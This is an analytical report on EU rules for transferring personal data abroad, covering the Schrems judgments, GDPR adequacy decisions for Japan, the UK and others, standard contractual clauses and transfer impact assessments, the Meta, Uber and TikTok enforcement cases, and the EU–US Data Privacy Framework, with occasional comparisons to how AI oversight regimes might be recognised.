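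The judges upheld standard contractual clauses. They agreed with the Irish Commissioner that a contract cannot bind a foreign government, but approving contract terms, unlike issuing an adequacy decision, involves no finding about any particular country. The approval is valid as long as the terms work in practice and somebody stops the transfer when they cannot. This condition gave rise to the transfer impact assessment, which the exporter must complete before sending anything. If foreign law would defeat the contract and extra safeguards cannot help, the exporter must stop the transfer. If it does not, the data protection authority must step in. The judgment left individual companies to assess the same American laws that the Commission, with far greater resources, had just misjudged.

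### Why the Commission approved twice

The Court of Justice had now rejected two American arrangements that the Commission had approved. The Commission may have approved them because it wanted data to keep flowing, or because the law was unclear and it guessed wrong.

The case that the Commission was honestly uncertain in 2016 is stronger than it looks in hindsight. The 2015 judges had struck down Safe Harbor without analysing American surveillance statutes, and they had condemned "generalised" access to communications. The Commission could reasonably reply that Section 702 worked through selectors, and cite the American oversight board's finding that the programme consisted entirely of targeting specific people. The judges of 2020 cited an opinion on airline passenger data for the rule that a law must itself define the limits of an interference. The underlying idea was older, but the opinion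 dated from July 2017, a year after the Commission adopted Privacy Shield. At the first annual review, three months after the opinion appeared, the Commission still found American protection adequate.

Uncertainty is a much weaker explanation for the Ombudsperson. In its 2015 judgment, the Court of Justice had said that people need legal remedies to see, correct or erase their data. The European Commission quoted that passage and answered it in a footnote, arguing that it described protection inside the EU and that a third country could use other means. It also relied on the European Court of Human Rights, which accepts supervision by bodies other than courts if they are independent of the agencies and have effective powers. Yet the Ombudsperson depended on inspectors general for investigations, and the Commission acknowledged in its decision that they can issue only non-binding recommendations.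 Privacy International had already objected in *A paper shield does not protect privacy* (2017) that the Ombudsperson was not independent of the executive, and that PPD-28 restricted the use of foreigners' data but not its bulk collection. Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025), in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?*, conclude that the first ruling may have surprised some people but that the second was foreseeable, and they are right at least about remedies.

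The evidence of political pressure is circumstantial. In 2013 the Commission had kept Safe Harbor in place partly to spare the companies that used it. When it published the first review of Privacy Shield, its vice-president Andrus Ansip said that it stood "strongly behind" the arrangement, according to SCL's *Privacy Shield Works, says EU Commission* (2017). The justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, called transatlantic transfers "essential for our economy", though she added that the right to data protection had to be ensured. This does not prove that anyone in the Commission approved a scheme they believed to be unlawful. But the Commission resolved each doubt in favour of continuing the transfers, whereas a body that was merely unsure of the law might have suspended or narrowed the decision when Congress ignored its request on Section 702.

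The Commission also had limited bargaining power. The Obama administration could offer directives and letters, but only Congress could rewrite Section 702. The Commission noted that PPD-28 would outlast a change of administration, but a later president could still withdraw it. Nash makes the same point about the executive order behind the present framework. The Commission therefore had to choose between executive commitments and no arrangement, and economic pressure made the second option hard to consider.

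The procedure did little to correct for this. The Commission announced its political agreement with Washington in February 2016, and the Working Party gave its opinion in April, when rejecting the text would have meant reopening a deal between governments. The member states' committee can block an adequacy decision, but Lynskey and colleagues found that it has never done so. Parliament could object but had no power to block the decision. An AI equivalence procedure would have the same weakness if the body that negotiated with a foreign government also judged that government's supervision, and other bodies could only give advisory opinions. The Court of Justice, the only institution able to overrule the Commission, took four years to invalidate Privacy Shield, and did so in a case that began with a complaint about a different transfer mechanism.

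## 2018 to 2026: how the Commission finds a country adequate under the GDPR

Privacy Shield was still in force when the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Article 45 of the new law kept the adequacy decision but described in more detail what the Commission must examine. It also wrote into law the periodic checks that the Court of Justice had demanded in Schrems I. Under Article 45, the Commission has since approved Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, the European Patent Organisation, Brazil and the current American framework.

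### From first talks to adoption

A government cannot formally apply for an adequacy decision, as Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, told Canadian members of parliament in 2017 (transcript on openparliament.ca). The Commission chooses its partners, although it welcomes expressions of interest. Under the 1995 directive, diplomats from Andorra, Argentina, Israel and Uruguay made the first approach. The talks have no set timetable. Kuner, cited by Lynskey and colleagues, observes that they produce an informal commitment by the other country to bring its law into line with the EU's. Either side can end the talks at this stage, and no other body has a formal say.

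Article 45(2) requires the Commission to assess three things. It looks at the country's legal order, including respect for human rights, data protection rules, the powers of police and intelligence agencies to obtain data, and the remedies open to people whose data is transferred. It must also establish that the country has at least one independent supervisory authority that functions effectively. Lastly, it considers the country's international commitments.

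The most important of these commitments is Convention 108, the 1981 data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can join. *Exchanging and Protecting Personal Data in a Globalised World* (2017), the policy paper that set the European Commission's adequacy strategy, described the convention as the only binding multilateral instrument on data protection and encouraged other countries to join. Membership helps a country's case, but Japan obtained an adequacy decision without joining, and Mauritius and Senegal, which had both ratified the convention by 2017, still have none.

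Once the Commission has a draft, the EDPB gives a non-binding opinion. The EDPB has less influence over the text than its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, which dealt with foreign authorities directly. The Working Party put questions to New Zealand's privacy commissioner, for example, and sent Israel a letter on issues that needed reform, and Israel replied with a long report. The EDPB mostly works from documents that the Commission supplies, and it receives them after the Commission has settled the main points with the other government. In the British case, the Commission published its drafts before it began the formal procedure.

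The member states' representatives vote next, in a committee that met 25 times between the GDPR's entry into force and April 2025. Only this committee can stop the Commission from adopting a decision, but it has never done so. The Commission chairs the meetings, sets the agenda and writes the text, which the committee can only accept or reject. The public learns little about the vote; for the Data Privacy Framework, the published record gave only the number of states on each side and the populations they represented.

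Parliament has no vote, and neither its resolutions nor its formal requests to change or withdraw a decision bind the Commission.

If the committee approves, the Commission adopts the decision, which must state the territory and sectors it covers and provide for a review at least every four years. The Commission normally needs the committee's approval again to repeal, amend or suspend a decision, though it can act immediately in an emergency. Such a step does not make earlier transfers unlawful, and exporters can still use contracts to transfer data. The Commission must also start talks with the country to fix the problem.

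National authorities can meanwhile stop transfers to a particular foreign company. Older adequacy decisions restricted this power, as Safe Harbor had, until the Commission removed the restrictions from all of them in December 2016.

### The checklist

The assessors work from the Article 29 Working Party's *Adequacy Referential* (2018), usually cited as WP254, which the Working Party wrote to replace the central chapter of WP12. It sets out what a foreign system must contain:

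| Part | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Rules for all personal data | Basic concepts consistent with the EU's; lawful grounds for using data; a specific purpose; accurate and proportionate data; limits on how long organisations keep it; security; transparency; rights to see, correct and erase data and to object; restrictions on onward transfers |
| Rules for particular uses | Extra safeguards for sensitive data; a free right to refuse direct marketing; limits on decisions made solely by automated means, with a right to an explanation and to contest them |
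| Enforcement | An independent supervisory authority; a good level of compliance; organisations that can demonstrate their compliance; help and redress for individuals, including compensation |
| Government access | Clear, precise and accessible rules; proof that access is necessary and proportionate; independent oversight; effective remedies |

The first row contains WP12's six principles and adds basic concepts, lawful grounds and limits on keeping data. The changes to enforcement are more important. In 1998 the Working Party let a country meet its goals by its own means, even without a data protection authority. By 2018 it required an independent authority that takes no instructions and can open investigations on its own initiative, and it told assessors to consider the authority's staff and budget. A country may still use its own methods, but it has less freedom than the phrase "essential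 equivalence" suggests.

The four guarantees on government access come from a paper the Working Party wrote in 2016, after Schrems I. A country must satisfy all four, for both its police and its intelligence agencies. The guarantees address the problem that led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down both Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield.

### Japan, the first decision under the new rules

The EU and Japan began talks in January 2017. Japan had recently amended its main privacy statute, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, and set up an independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC). The amended act came into force that May, but the two sides still found several points where Japanese law gave less protection than the GDPR.

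Japan closed these gaps without amending the act again. In June 2018 its cabinet empowered the PPC to make stricter rules for data from particular foreign countries, and three days later the PPC adopted a set of Supplementary Rules for data arriving from the EU under an adequacy decision. They form an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019), the decision on Japan:

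| Subject | Japanese law | Supplementary Rule for EU data |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Covered race, creed, medical history and criminal record, among others, but not sex life, sexual orientation or trade-union membership | Companies must treat these three as sensitive too |
| Short-lived data | Left data due for deletion within six months out of the category to which some individual rights applied | The rights apply however soon the company plans to delete the data |
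| Purpose | Required companies to check and record how a supplier had obtained the data | Companies must also record the purpose for which the data came from the EU, and keep to it |
| Onward transfers | Allowed transfers to a foreign recipient certified under an international framework | The company needs the person's informed consent, a recipient in a country Japan recognises, or a binding arrangement, apart from a few statutory exceptions |
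| Anonymised data | Used a looser definition than the GDPR | The definition matches the GDPR's |

The rules bind companies, and the PPC and the Japanese courts can enforce them. But they protect only data from the EU. A hotel chain in Osaka that keeps the records of Belgian and Japanese guests in one database has to give the Belgians' records more protection, so it must tag them or store them separately. The EDPB doubted that the extra protection would last throughout the data's life. The European Parliament's *Adequacy of the protection of personal data afforded by Japan* (2018) raised the same concern and warned that companies might avoid the rules by routing data through another country.

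Japan's solution shows that a country can become adequate by adding protections only for data transferred from the EU, without raising the standard for its own people. This works because a company can label a record by its origin. A government seeking recognition for its AI oversight could hardly copy this approach where the safety of a whole model is at stake, because a developer cannot make a model safe only for its European users.

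On government access to data, the Commission relied largely on another annex, in which Japanese ministers and agency heads described the applicable law and gave assurances about how they followed it. CR-online (2018) reported that Japan also agreed to a new complaints mechanism for Europeans, which the PPC would run.

Parliament regretted that these assurances were less binding than the Supplementary Rules and pointed to press reports of surveillance by Japan's Directorate for Signals Intelligence. The Commission replied in its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2019) that the reports were unsubstantiated and that the Japanese government's assurances contradicted them. This reply is weak because it uses a government's word to dismiss evidence about that government. The Commission's better argument was that the directorate monitors military radio and satellite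 traffic and does not collect data held by companies. The assurances mostly described existing Japanese law, so the Commission depended on them less than it had on American letters and directives in 2016.

Parliament has limited influence over adequacy decisions, as its resolution on the draft decision for Japan shows. Members adopted the resolution by 516 votes to 26, with 11 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the adequacy of the protection of personal data* (2018). They generally welcomed the draft but questioned Japan's narrower definition of personal data, its low fines and its lack of general rules on automated decisions. The Commission replied that it did not ultimately share these concerns. It added explanations to the decision's preamble and a paragraph committing itself to continuous monitoring, but it did not ask Japan for further rules.

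The Commission adopted its decision on Japan on 23 January 2019, two years after talks began and less than five months after it started the formal stage by approving the draft on 5 September 2018. Japan's recognition of the EU took effect the same day. This was the first mutual adequacy arrangement, though legally it consists of two separate findings, and each side can revoke its own unilaterally. Parliament had warned against letting the exchange become "tit-for-tat", because the GDPR requires an objective assessment whatever the other side offers in return.

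The decision does not cover the press, professional writers, universities, or religious or political bodies when they use data in those roles, because Japanese law exempts them. The European Commission can suspend the decision if companies ignore the Supplementary Rules or if Japanese authorities break their assurances. It can also propose suspension if it cannot tell whether protection is still adequate because Japan fails to cooperate. This last ground would be valuable to a government that recognises another's AI oversight, because it would not have to prove a failure that the other government was hiding.

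The Commission was supposed to evaluate the Japan decision within two years but published its first report in April 2023, more than four years after adoption. It found that the EU and Japanese systems had moved closer together (European Commission, 2023). Japan had amended its data protection act in 2020 and 2021 and adapted the Supplementary Rules to match.

### Partial, temporary and institutional decisions

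Some adequacy decisions are partial or time-limited. The 2001 decision on Canada covers only businesses subject to its federal private-sector privacy law, so a European exporter still needs another legal basis to send data to a Canadian government department. The Commission considers partial decisions suitable where a country has several privacy laws or a federal constitution. A foreign government could in principle take the same approach to AI in the United States, recognising one state's regime but not another's.

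The Commission named Japan and South Korea as priorities in January 2017, but the Korean decision took much longer than the Japanese one. The Commission adopted it in December 2021.

The main risk with the United Kingdom was that its law would later diverge from the EU's. The two closely matched when it left, because it had applied the GDPR as a member state. On 28 June 2021 the Commission adopted two adequacy decisions for the UK, one under the GDPR and one for police and criminal justice data, which no other country's adequacy decision covers. Adequacy decisions ordinarily continue unless the Commission ends them, but it set these two to expire after four years unless it renewed them.

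By 2025 the United Kingdom had changed its law. Lynskey and colleagues write that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets a smart doorbell maker, for instance, justify using recordings for public security without weighing the interests of the people recorded. They also argue that a 2024 amendment letting intelligence agencies examine some large datasets without a judge's approval is incompatible with the Court of Justice's case law. The Commission granted a "technical extension" in June 2025 and renewed both decisions in December. It had to reassess UK law because the decisions were due to expire, but it could postpone the deadline.

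The European Patent Organisation, which grants patents for much of Europe but is not an EU body, became the first international organisation with an adequacy decision in July 2025. Brazil followed on 26 January 2026. According to Rijo, the Commission asked for the EDPB's view on Brazil on 5 September 2025 and received a 145-page response two months later. As with Japan, the formal stage took less than five months. Kenya may be next. The Commission has reported progress towards a mutual arrangement, which would be the first with an African country.

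The formal stage is thus fairly quick, and the talks before it take most of the time. There are no official statistics on those talks, since the Commission does not always disclose when or how they began.

### The 2024 review

Eleven adequacy decisions made under the 1995 directive remained in force under the GDPR: those on Andorra, Argentina, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay. The Commission had adopted all of them before Schrems I, when "adequate" still had a looser meaning. The GDPR required the Commission to report on them by 2020, but it did not do so until 15 January 2024, when it concluded that all eleven countries and territories still provided adequate protection.

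Lynskey and colleagues compared these findings with the Working Party's original opinions and found old gaps still open. In 2001, for example, the Working Party had encouraged Canada to give sensitive data specific protection. By 2024 Canada had only its regulators' interpretation of which data counted as sensitive. The Working Party had also wanted contracts or similar safeguards when Canadian companies passed European data to other countries, but the researchers found that Canadian law still required little beyond transparency. The Commission approved Israel even though some of the country's improvements were not yet in statute.

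The Commission could answer that essential equivalence concerns a country's system as a whole, so a single gap does not disqualify it. This argument is persuasive for sensitive data, which a regulator can protect by interpreting general rules strictly. It is less convincing for onward transfers, because a company can use a gap in those rules to send European data to a country with hardly any protection.

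The Commission did not formally consult the EDPB for the review. The GDPR requires the EDPB to give an opinion on adequacy, "including" on whether a country no longer meets the standard, and the Commission seems to have concluded that it needs no opinion when it intends to keep a decision in place. Lynskey and colleagues read the provision as covering reviews in general. Their reading fits the procedure better, since outside advice is most useful before the Commission has decided that nothing is wrong. The EDPB's chair later wrote to the justice commissioner asking for more detailed reports in future, and noted that the Commission had not applied every criterion consistently, including the one on safeguards for automated decisions.

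The adequacy list has grown to sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation, and the Commission has never removed a country from it on its own initiative. The Court of Justice invalidated Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, and Hungary stopped needing its decision when it joined the EU.

This record has two possible explanations. The prospect of losing adequacy may persuade governments to maintain or improve their laws, so the Commission rarely needs to withdraw it. All eleven countries and territories in the 2024 review had reformed their laws since their original decisions. The Commission may also be reluctant to disrupt trade and offend a partner, as it was when it left Safe Harbor in force after the Snowden disclosures. The late reviews and the gaps in Canadian law suggest that reluctance plays at least some part. A similar delay would be more serious for frontier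 AI, where a review several years late could miss whole generations of models.

### Does trade decide who gets assessed?

The Commission published its criteria for choosing partners in its 2017 policy paper. It considers:

- the EU's actual or potential trade with the country, including any free trade agreement;
- the amount of personal data flowing there from the EU;
- whether the country is a pioneer in data protection that could serve as a model for its region;
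- the overall political relationship, especially shared values and objectives.

Lynskey and colleagues report that Kuner and Zanfir-Fortuna take this list as confirmation that economics and politics influence the EU's approach to data flows. Czerniawski argues that the Commission cannot be an "independent assessor" because it wants a particular outcome. The Commission usually reaches a political understanding before it seeks expert advice, which supports this criticism.

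The Commission defends these criteria by saying that it uses them only to choose which countries to talk to, and that it then judges adequacy under Article 45. It also keeps adequacy talks separate from trade negotiations and insists that "privacy is not a commodity to be traded". *Exchanging and protecting personal data in a globalised world*, an opinion from the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, called the criteria well balanced and reasonable.

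The criteria are easy to defend as a way of choosing where to begin, because assessments take years and it makes sense to start with the countries that receive the most European data. But it is hard to keep the choice of a country separate from the judgment of it when the same institution makes both. By the time the Commission examined Japanese surveillance law, it had already decided that a good relationship with Japan mattered. After Schrems II, the President of the Court of Justice said that "the rule of law is not up for sale". The Commission, by contrast, praised adequacy decisions in its 2024 review for amplifying the benefits of trade agreements.

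The selection process also disadvantages countries that the Commission never approaches. A small country with excellent privacy law has no right to an assessment, a deadline or a reasoned refusal. It may not know what the Commission would accept. Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, interviewed Commission officials and learned that when a country's own law falls short, they can base a decision on that law combined with other transfer tools. The GDPR does not make this option explicit, and Saluste found that only countries already in talks had heard of it. An AI recognition scheme could avoid this unfairness fairly easily by letting any government apply and requiring a published answer within a fixed time.

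## 2020 to 2026: transfers without an adequacy decision

Most countries, including India and China, have no adequacy decision, so companies that send personal data there need another transfer tool and, since Schrems II, a transfer impact assessment.

Standard contractual clauses are the most widely used tool, as Lynskey and colleagues note, and two industry surveys support this. In a 2019 survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the consultancy EY, 88% of respondents who moved data out of the EU used the clauses, while 60% used Privacy Shield, which was still valid. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, surveyed almost 300 companies with other business groups in late 2020 and put the figure for the clauses at 85%. Both surveys probably underrepresent small firms, many of which transfer data abroad by signing up for an online service.

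### The 2021 clauses

The Commission's older clauses, from 2001 and 2010, suited a simple transfer from a European company to one foreign recipient. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021) replaced them with general terms and four modules. The module depends on whether each party is a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf.

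| Module | Sender | Recipient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Controller | Controller | A Danish hotel chain sends bookings to an independent tour operator in Peru |
| Two | Controller | Processor | A clinic in Lisbon sends dictated notes to typists in the Philippines |
| Three | Processor | Another processor | A German web host gives a support contractor in Egypt access to its clients' files |
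| Four | Processor | The controller it works for | A Polish payroll company returns salary files to its client in Mexico |

The parties may add terms that do not contradict the clauses or weaken people's rights. The people whose data they transfer can enforce most of the contract without having signed it, and can claim compensation for a breach. The foreign recipient also accepts the jurisdiction of European courts and data protection authorities, and agrees to audits by those authorities.

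Both parties must state that they have no reason to believe local law would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. First, they must consider the kind of data, the recipient, the law and practice of the destination, and any extra safeguards. They may use court rulings and reports from oversight bodies as evidence. Under strict conditions, they may also rely on their own documented experience, such as a record showing that no government agency has ever asked the recipient for data.

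If an authority demands the data, the recipient must tell the exporter and, where possible, the person concerned, and keep a record of the request and its reply. It must review whether the request is legal and contest it, on appeal if necessary, when it has reasonable grounds to think the request breaks the destination country's law. This duty helps when an official exceeds their powers, but not when an order is intrusive yet lawful where the recipient is based. In that case the recipient must tell the exporter that it can no longer comply with the contract, and the exporter must normally suspend the transfer.

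Module Four's requirements are lighter. A processor that only returns a foreign client's own data does not have to assess the client's local law, because the data was already subject to that law. It has to do so only if it adds data it collected in the EU.

### Binding corporate rules

Article 47 of the GDPR lets a multinational adopt one set of binding corporate rules for data transfers within the group, instead of many contracts among its subsidiaries. The rules must bind every participating company and its employees and give individuals enforceable rights. A group company in the EU must also accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU.

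The group applies to one national data protection authority, usually in the country of its European headquarters. Other authorities comment on the draft, the EDPB gives an opinion, and the lead authority then approves the rules. The EDPB has eight weeks for its opinion, or fourteen in complex cases, but the earlier exchanges over the draft take much longer. Lawyers commonly tell clients to allow one to two years for the whole process.

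Authorities had approved binding corporate rules for about 130 groups when the GDPR took effect in 2018, and they have approved several dozen more since. By comparison, more than 3,200 companies had joined Safe Harbor by September 2013. Approving a group's rules does not settle whether a country's surveillance law is acceptable, so the group still needs a transfer impact assessment for the countries where its subsidiaries receive data.

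### A payroll company sends records to India

The EDPB's Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021, explain how to carry out these assessments in six steps. Suppose a payroll company in Ghent wants to hire an Indian contractor to store backup copies of its files in a Mumbai data centre and to correct payslips in Bengaluru, where clerks would open employees' records.

The company first has to map its transfers. Its files contain names, salaries, bank details and sick leave records. Letting clerks in India read these files counts as a transfer, even if the files stay on a server in Belgium. The company should also remove any information the clerks do not need.

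The company's second step is to choose a transfer tool. India has no adequacy decision, so the company uses standard contractual clauses. It is a processor because it handles payroll on behalf of employers. The Indian contractor is also a processor, so the company needs Module Three of the clauses.

The third step, assessing Indian law and practice, is the hardest. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the government order the interception or decryption of information on any computer, for purposes including national security and the investigation of any offence. A senior official approves the order and a committee of officials reviews it, but no judge is involved. Anyone who refuses to help with decryption risks up to seven years in prison. The company compares this power with the four guarantees on government access that the Commission's assessors use. The power is set out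 in published law, but its purposes are broad, its oversight is not independent of the executive, and people who never learn of an order can hardly challenge it.

India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a constitutional right in 2017, and India passed a general data protection law in 2023. But that law exempts Indian contractors from most of its duties when they process foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign company. A cautious assessor would conclude that the contract alone does not give the Belgian employees essentially equivalent protection.

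The fourth step is to find supplementary measures that close the gap, and the answer differs for the two services. Encryption works for the backups. The company encrypts the files in Ghent with a method strong enough that a government cannot break it, and keeps the keys in Belgium. If the Indian authorities seize the files, they cannot read them, and the contractor cannot decrypt them even if the penalty for refusing is severe.

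Encryption can protect the records on the way to Bengaluru and on the contractor's disks, but not when the clerks open them. The clerks have to read the payslips to correct them, and the Indian government can order the contractor to hand over what its clerks can see. The EDPB wrote that it could not envisage an effective technical measure for this kind of access where the authorities' powers go too far. A promise in the contract does not help either, because it does not bind the government.

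The company could still replace names and bank details with codes and keep the key in Belgium, so that the clerks correct figures without knowing whose they are. This works only if the authorities could not identify the employees by combining the figures with other information. The company could also go ahead without further measures if it can show, with reliable evidence that others can check, that it has no reason to believe the authorities will use Section 69 on this kind of data in practice. Neither the contractor's word nor the mere absence of past requests is enough. If the company can do neither, it has to keep the work in Europe.

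The fifth step covers formalities. The company can add stricter terms to the clauses without approval, but its data protection authority must approve terms that contradict them. Finally, the company has to repeat the assessment at suitable intervals. India is bringing its 2023 law into force in stages, so this company would have to repeat it fairly soon.

### Meta and Uber

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the successor to the Commissioner in the Schrems cases, fined Facebook's owner Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 and gave it five months to suspend transfers of personal data to the United States. Meta had used the 2021 clauses and added its own safeguards, but the DPC found that these "did not address the risks" to people's rights, according to ITPro's *Meta to fight “unjustified” record $1.3 billion GDPR fine*. The Court of Justice had already found American surveillance law deficient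 in Schrems II, and Facebook, like the clerks in Bengaluru, needed readable data to do its work.

The DPC had proposed a suspension without a fine. Other national authorities objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute with a binding decision that required a fine. The Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework that July, before the five months ended, and Meta announced that it would rely on the framework instead.

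Meta challenged the EDPB's decision in the General Court (Case T-325/23), but that court had already ruled in a WhatsApp case that companies could contest only the national authority's final decision. The Court of Justice reversed the WhatsApp ruling in February 2026, holding that the EDPB's decisions directly affect a company when the national authority has no discretion in applying them. Healy and Hunt (2026), in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, expect Meta's challenge to go ahead as a result. Neither ruling dealt with American law or the merits of the fine.

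In July 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States, including location data, identity documents and some criminal and medical records. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Data transfers outside the EU* (2024). Uber had stopped using standard contractual clauses in August 2021 and had no other valid transfer tool for more than two years, according to Linklaters' *The Dutch Data Protection Authority has imposed a 290 million fine*. The Dutch authority therefore did not need to decide whether Uber had assessed American law well enough.

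Uber answered that its transfers had complied with the GDPR during three years of "immense uncertainty", as Privacy Laws & Business' *Uber to appeal Dutch DPA fine of €290m on data transfers* reports. This defence has some force because the Commission's 2021 decision approves the clauses only for recipients whose processing is not already subject to the GDPR. The Dutch authority evidently considered Uber's American parent subject to the GDPR, since it fined the parent as well as the Dutch subsidiary. A company in this position could reasonably wonder which clauses to sign. A few weeks after the fine became public, the Commission announced that it would write additional clauses for such recipients. Still, this gap in the clauses does not explain why Uber's drivers should have had no transfer safeguards at all. Uber contested the fine, and Privacy International expected the appeal to take four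 years (*Dutch DPA fines Uber €290 million*).

### TikTok

The TikTok case is the fullest test so far of what an assessment must contain. TikTok kept European users' data on servers in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia, but let staff of its parent group, ByteDance, access it from China for work such as research, customer support and content moderation. TikTok signed standard contractual clauses and had a leading Chinese law firm help prepare its assessments. It accepted that China's security laws fell short of European standards, but argued that, under a principle of territoriality, Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand data that staff in China only viewed remotely.

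The DPC rejected this argument in April 2025. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons (2026), TikTok had not addressed the possibility that the authorities would obtain data while staff in China were working with it. Because TikTok relied on territoriality, it had not examined the security laws in enough detail to show that users' data had essentially equivalent protection. TikTok's encryption and access controls kept out intruders, but they could not stop an authority with the legal power to demand what the staff could see.

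The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them, and gave it six months to comply or stop the transfers. The DPC made its findings on the assumption that no European data was stored in China. Late in the inquiry, TikTok admitted that, contrary to its earlier evidence, some European data had been stored there, which it had discovered in February 2025.

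TikTok appealed to the Irish High Court. Under Irish law the appeal automatically suspended the fines but not the order on transfers, so TikTok asked for a separate stay. It claimed that compliance would cost billions of euros that it could not recover if it won. The DPC replied that the transfers put the rights of 159 million monthly users at risk, as the High Court's *2025 IEHC 619* (2025) records. The High Court granted the stay in November 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld it in April 2026.

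In June 2026 the High Court decided the appeal and upheld both findings of breach. TikTok had argued that a company only needs to satisfy itself that protection is adequate. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) reports that the judge found this unworkable and held that a duty to carry out an assessment must mean a duty to carry out an adequate one. A regulator may find a breach if the assessment has a significant gap, without doing its own study of the foreign law. The judge also confirmed that a privacy notice must name the countries to which data is transferred.

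TikTok had more success challenging the remedy. The judge found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's €12 billion data security programme, did not justify a milder order. He cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question back to the DPC, which was reconsidering the transfer ban by the end of June, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

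The size of the fine also remains open. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* explains that the High Court upheld only the DPC's power to fine and left the amount for later, although some news reports in June said it had upheld the full €530 million. Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*, a running timeline of the case, records that on 29 July the High Court referred four questions to the Court of Justice about Article 83, the GDPR's article on fines.

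Long appeals are normal for the DPC's large cases. By early 2026 it had collected €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed on large technology companies since 2020, according to Business Recorder. That is less than 0.5%, though most of the rest is still before the courts and the DPC may eventually collect it. For now, the main deterrent is probably the threat of an order to stop a transfer, and TikTok's experience suggests that a company with a serious appeal can postpone such an order too.

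### What the assessments cost

There are few reliable figures for the cost of a single assessment. The best-known estimate covers the wider cost to British companies if the EU had refused the United Kingdom an adequacy decision after Brexit. *The Cost of Data Inadequacy* (McCann, Patel and Ruiz, 2020) estimates that they would have had to spend £1 billion to £1.6 billion, mostly on setting up standard contractual clauses. The average cost per company would have ranged from about £3,000 for a business with fewer than ten employees to about £163,000 for a large one.

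These figures are rough. They are based partly on interviews with lawyers and data protection officers, and they were published before the EDPB finalised its six steps, so they may understate the work of assessing foreign law. Still, the pattern is plausible. A large company pays more in total, but a shop with five employees has nobody on staff who could answer the questions, and £3,000 may exceed the annual price of the online service it wants to use.

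### Should companies judge foreign surveillance law?

Many exporters object that the law requires them to assess whether a foreign country protects personal data adequately, which the Commission got wrong twice with far greater resources. A payroll company in Ghent, for example, has no way to question an Indian security agency. If its assessment is wrong, it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, whereas the Commission paid no penalty for its mistakes.

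The system also wastes effort, since thousands of companies have to study the same foreign statutes and may reach different conclusions. The TikTok ruling does little to reduce this duplication, because a regulator can now fault a company's assessment without saying what the foreign law means. The next company that sends data to China still won't know which argument would succeed.

The DPC answers that protection has to continue when data leaves Europe, a position its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, is quoted on in Northeast Herald's *EU regulator fines China-based video app TikTok 530 million euros*. If a contract were enough regardless of local law, a company could send data to a country with unlimited surveillance by signing a form. The exporter chooses the destination and profits from the transfer, so it is reasonable to make it justify that choice. The duty can also improve protection,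 as in the Ghent example, where the company encrypts its backups and removes names that the clerks never needed to see.

The objection is strongest for the third step, the study of foreign law. An exporter knows things that no government does, such as which records it sends, who opens them and whether the recipient has ever received an official demand, but it has no comparable advantage in interpreting another country's security legislation. It would be fairer for a public body to publish an assessment of each major destination's laws and for the exporter to apply it to its own transfer. The same division of work would matter if a government asked individual AI developers to prove their safety in the absence of an equivalence finding.

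In 2021 the EDPB published a study it had commissioned on government access to data in China, India and Russia, which saves exporters some research. But the study does not represent the EDPB's official position, so a company that relies on it has no assurance that its own regulator will agree.

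## 2022 to 2026: the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and the challenges to it

For three years after Schrems II, no adequacy decision covered the United States. The EU and the US announced a new arrangement in March 2022. President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 that October, and on 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted Decision 2023/1795, which approves the Data Privacy Framework. The rules for companies changed little from Privacy Shield. The main change was the US government's promises about surveillance, and the legal dispute since has largely been about whether those promises are strong enough and will last.

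### Executive Order 14086

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) adds safeguards to American signals intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It applies to collection under both Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. The Attorney General issued a regulation on the same day to set up a new complaints body, the Data Protection Review Court. Together, the two texts answer the defects that the Court of Justice had found in 2020:

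| Defect found in Schrems II | American response in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nothing limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary | Agencies may collect only what is necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it |
| Agencies could collect data in bulk without clear limits | Bulk collection is allowed only if targeted collection could not reasonably do the job, and only for six listed purposes |
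| Europeans had no rights they could enforce | Europeans can complain without proving that anyone had them under surveillance |
| The Ombudsperson belonged to the State Department and had no protection from dismissal | The Review Court's judges come from outside the government, serve fixed terms and can lose their posts only for cause |
| The Ombudsperson could not bind the agencies | The Review Court's decisions bind them |

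"Necessary" and "proportionate" are EU legal terms, which Obama's 2014 directive had avoided. But the Attorney General's regulation requires the Review Court to interpret the order only in light of American law and legal tradition. An American judge could therefore accept a programme as proportionate when the Court of Justice would reject it. The order also lets the president add purposes for bulk collection and keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

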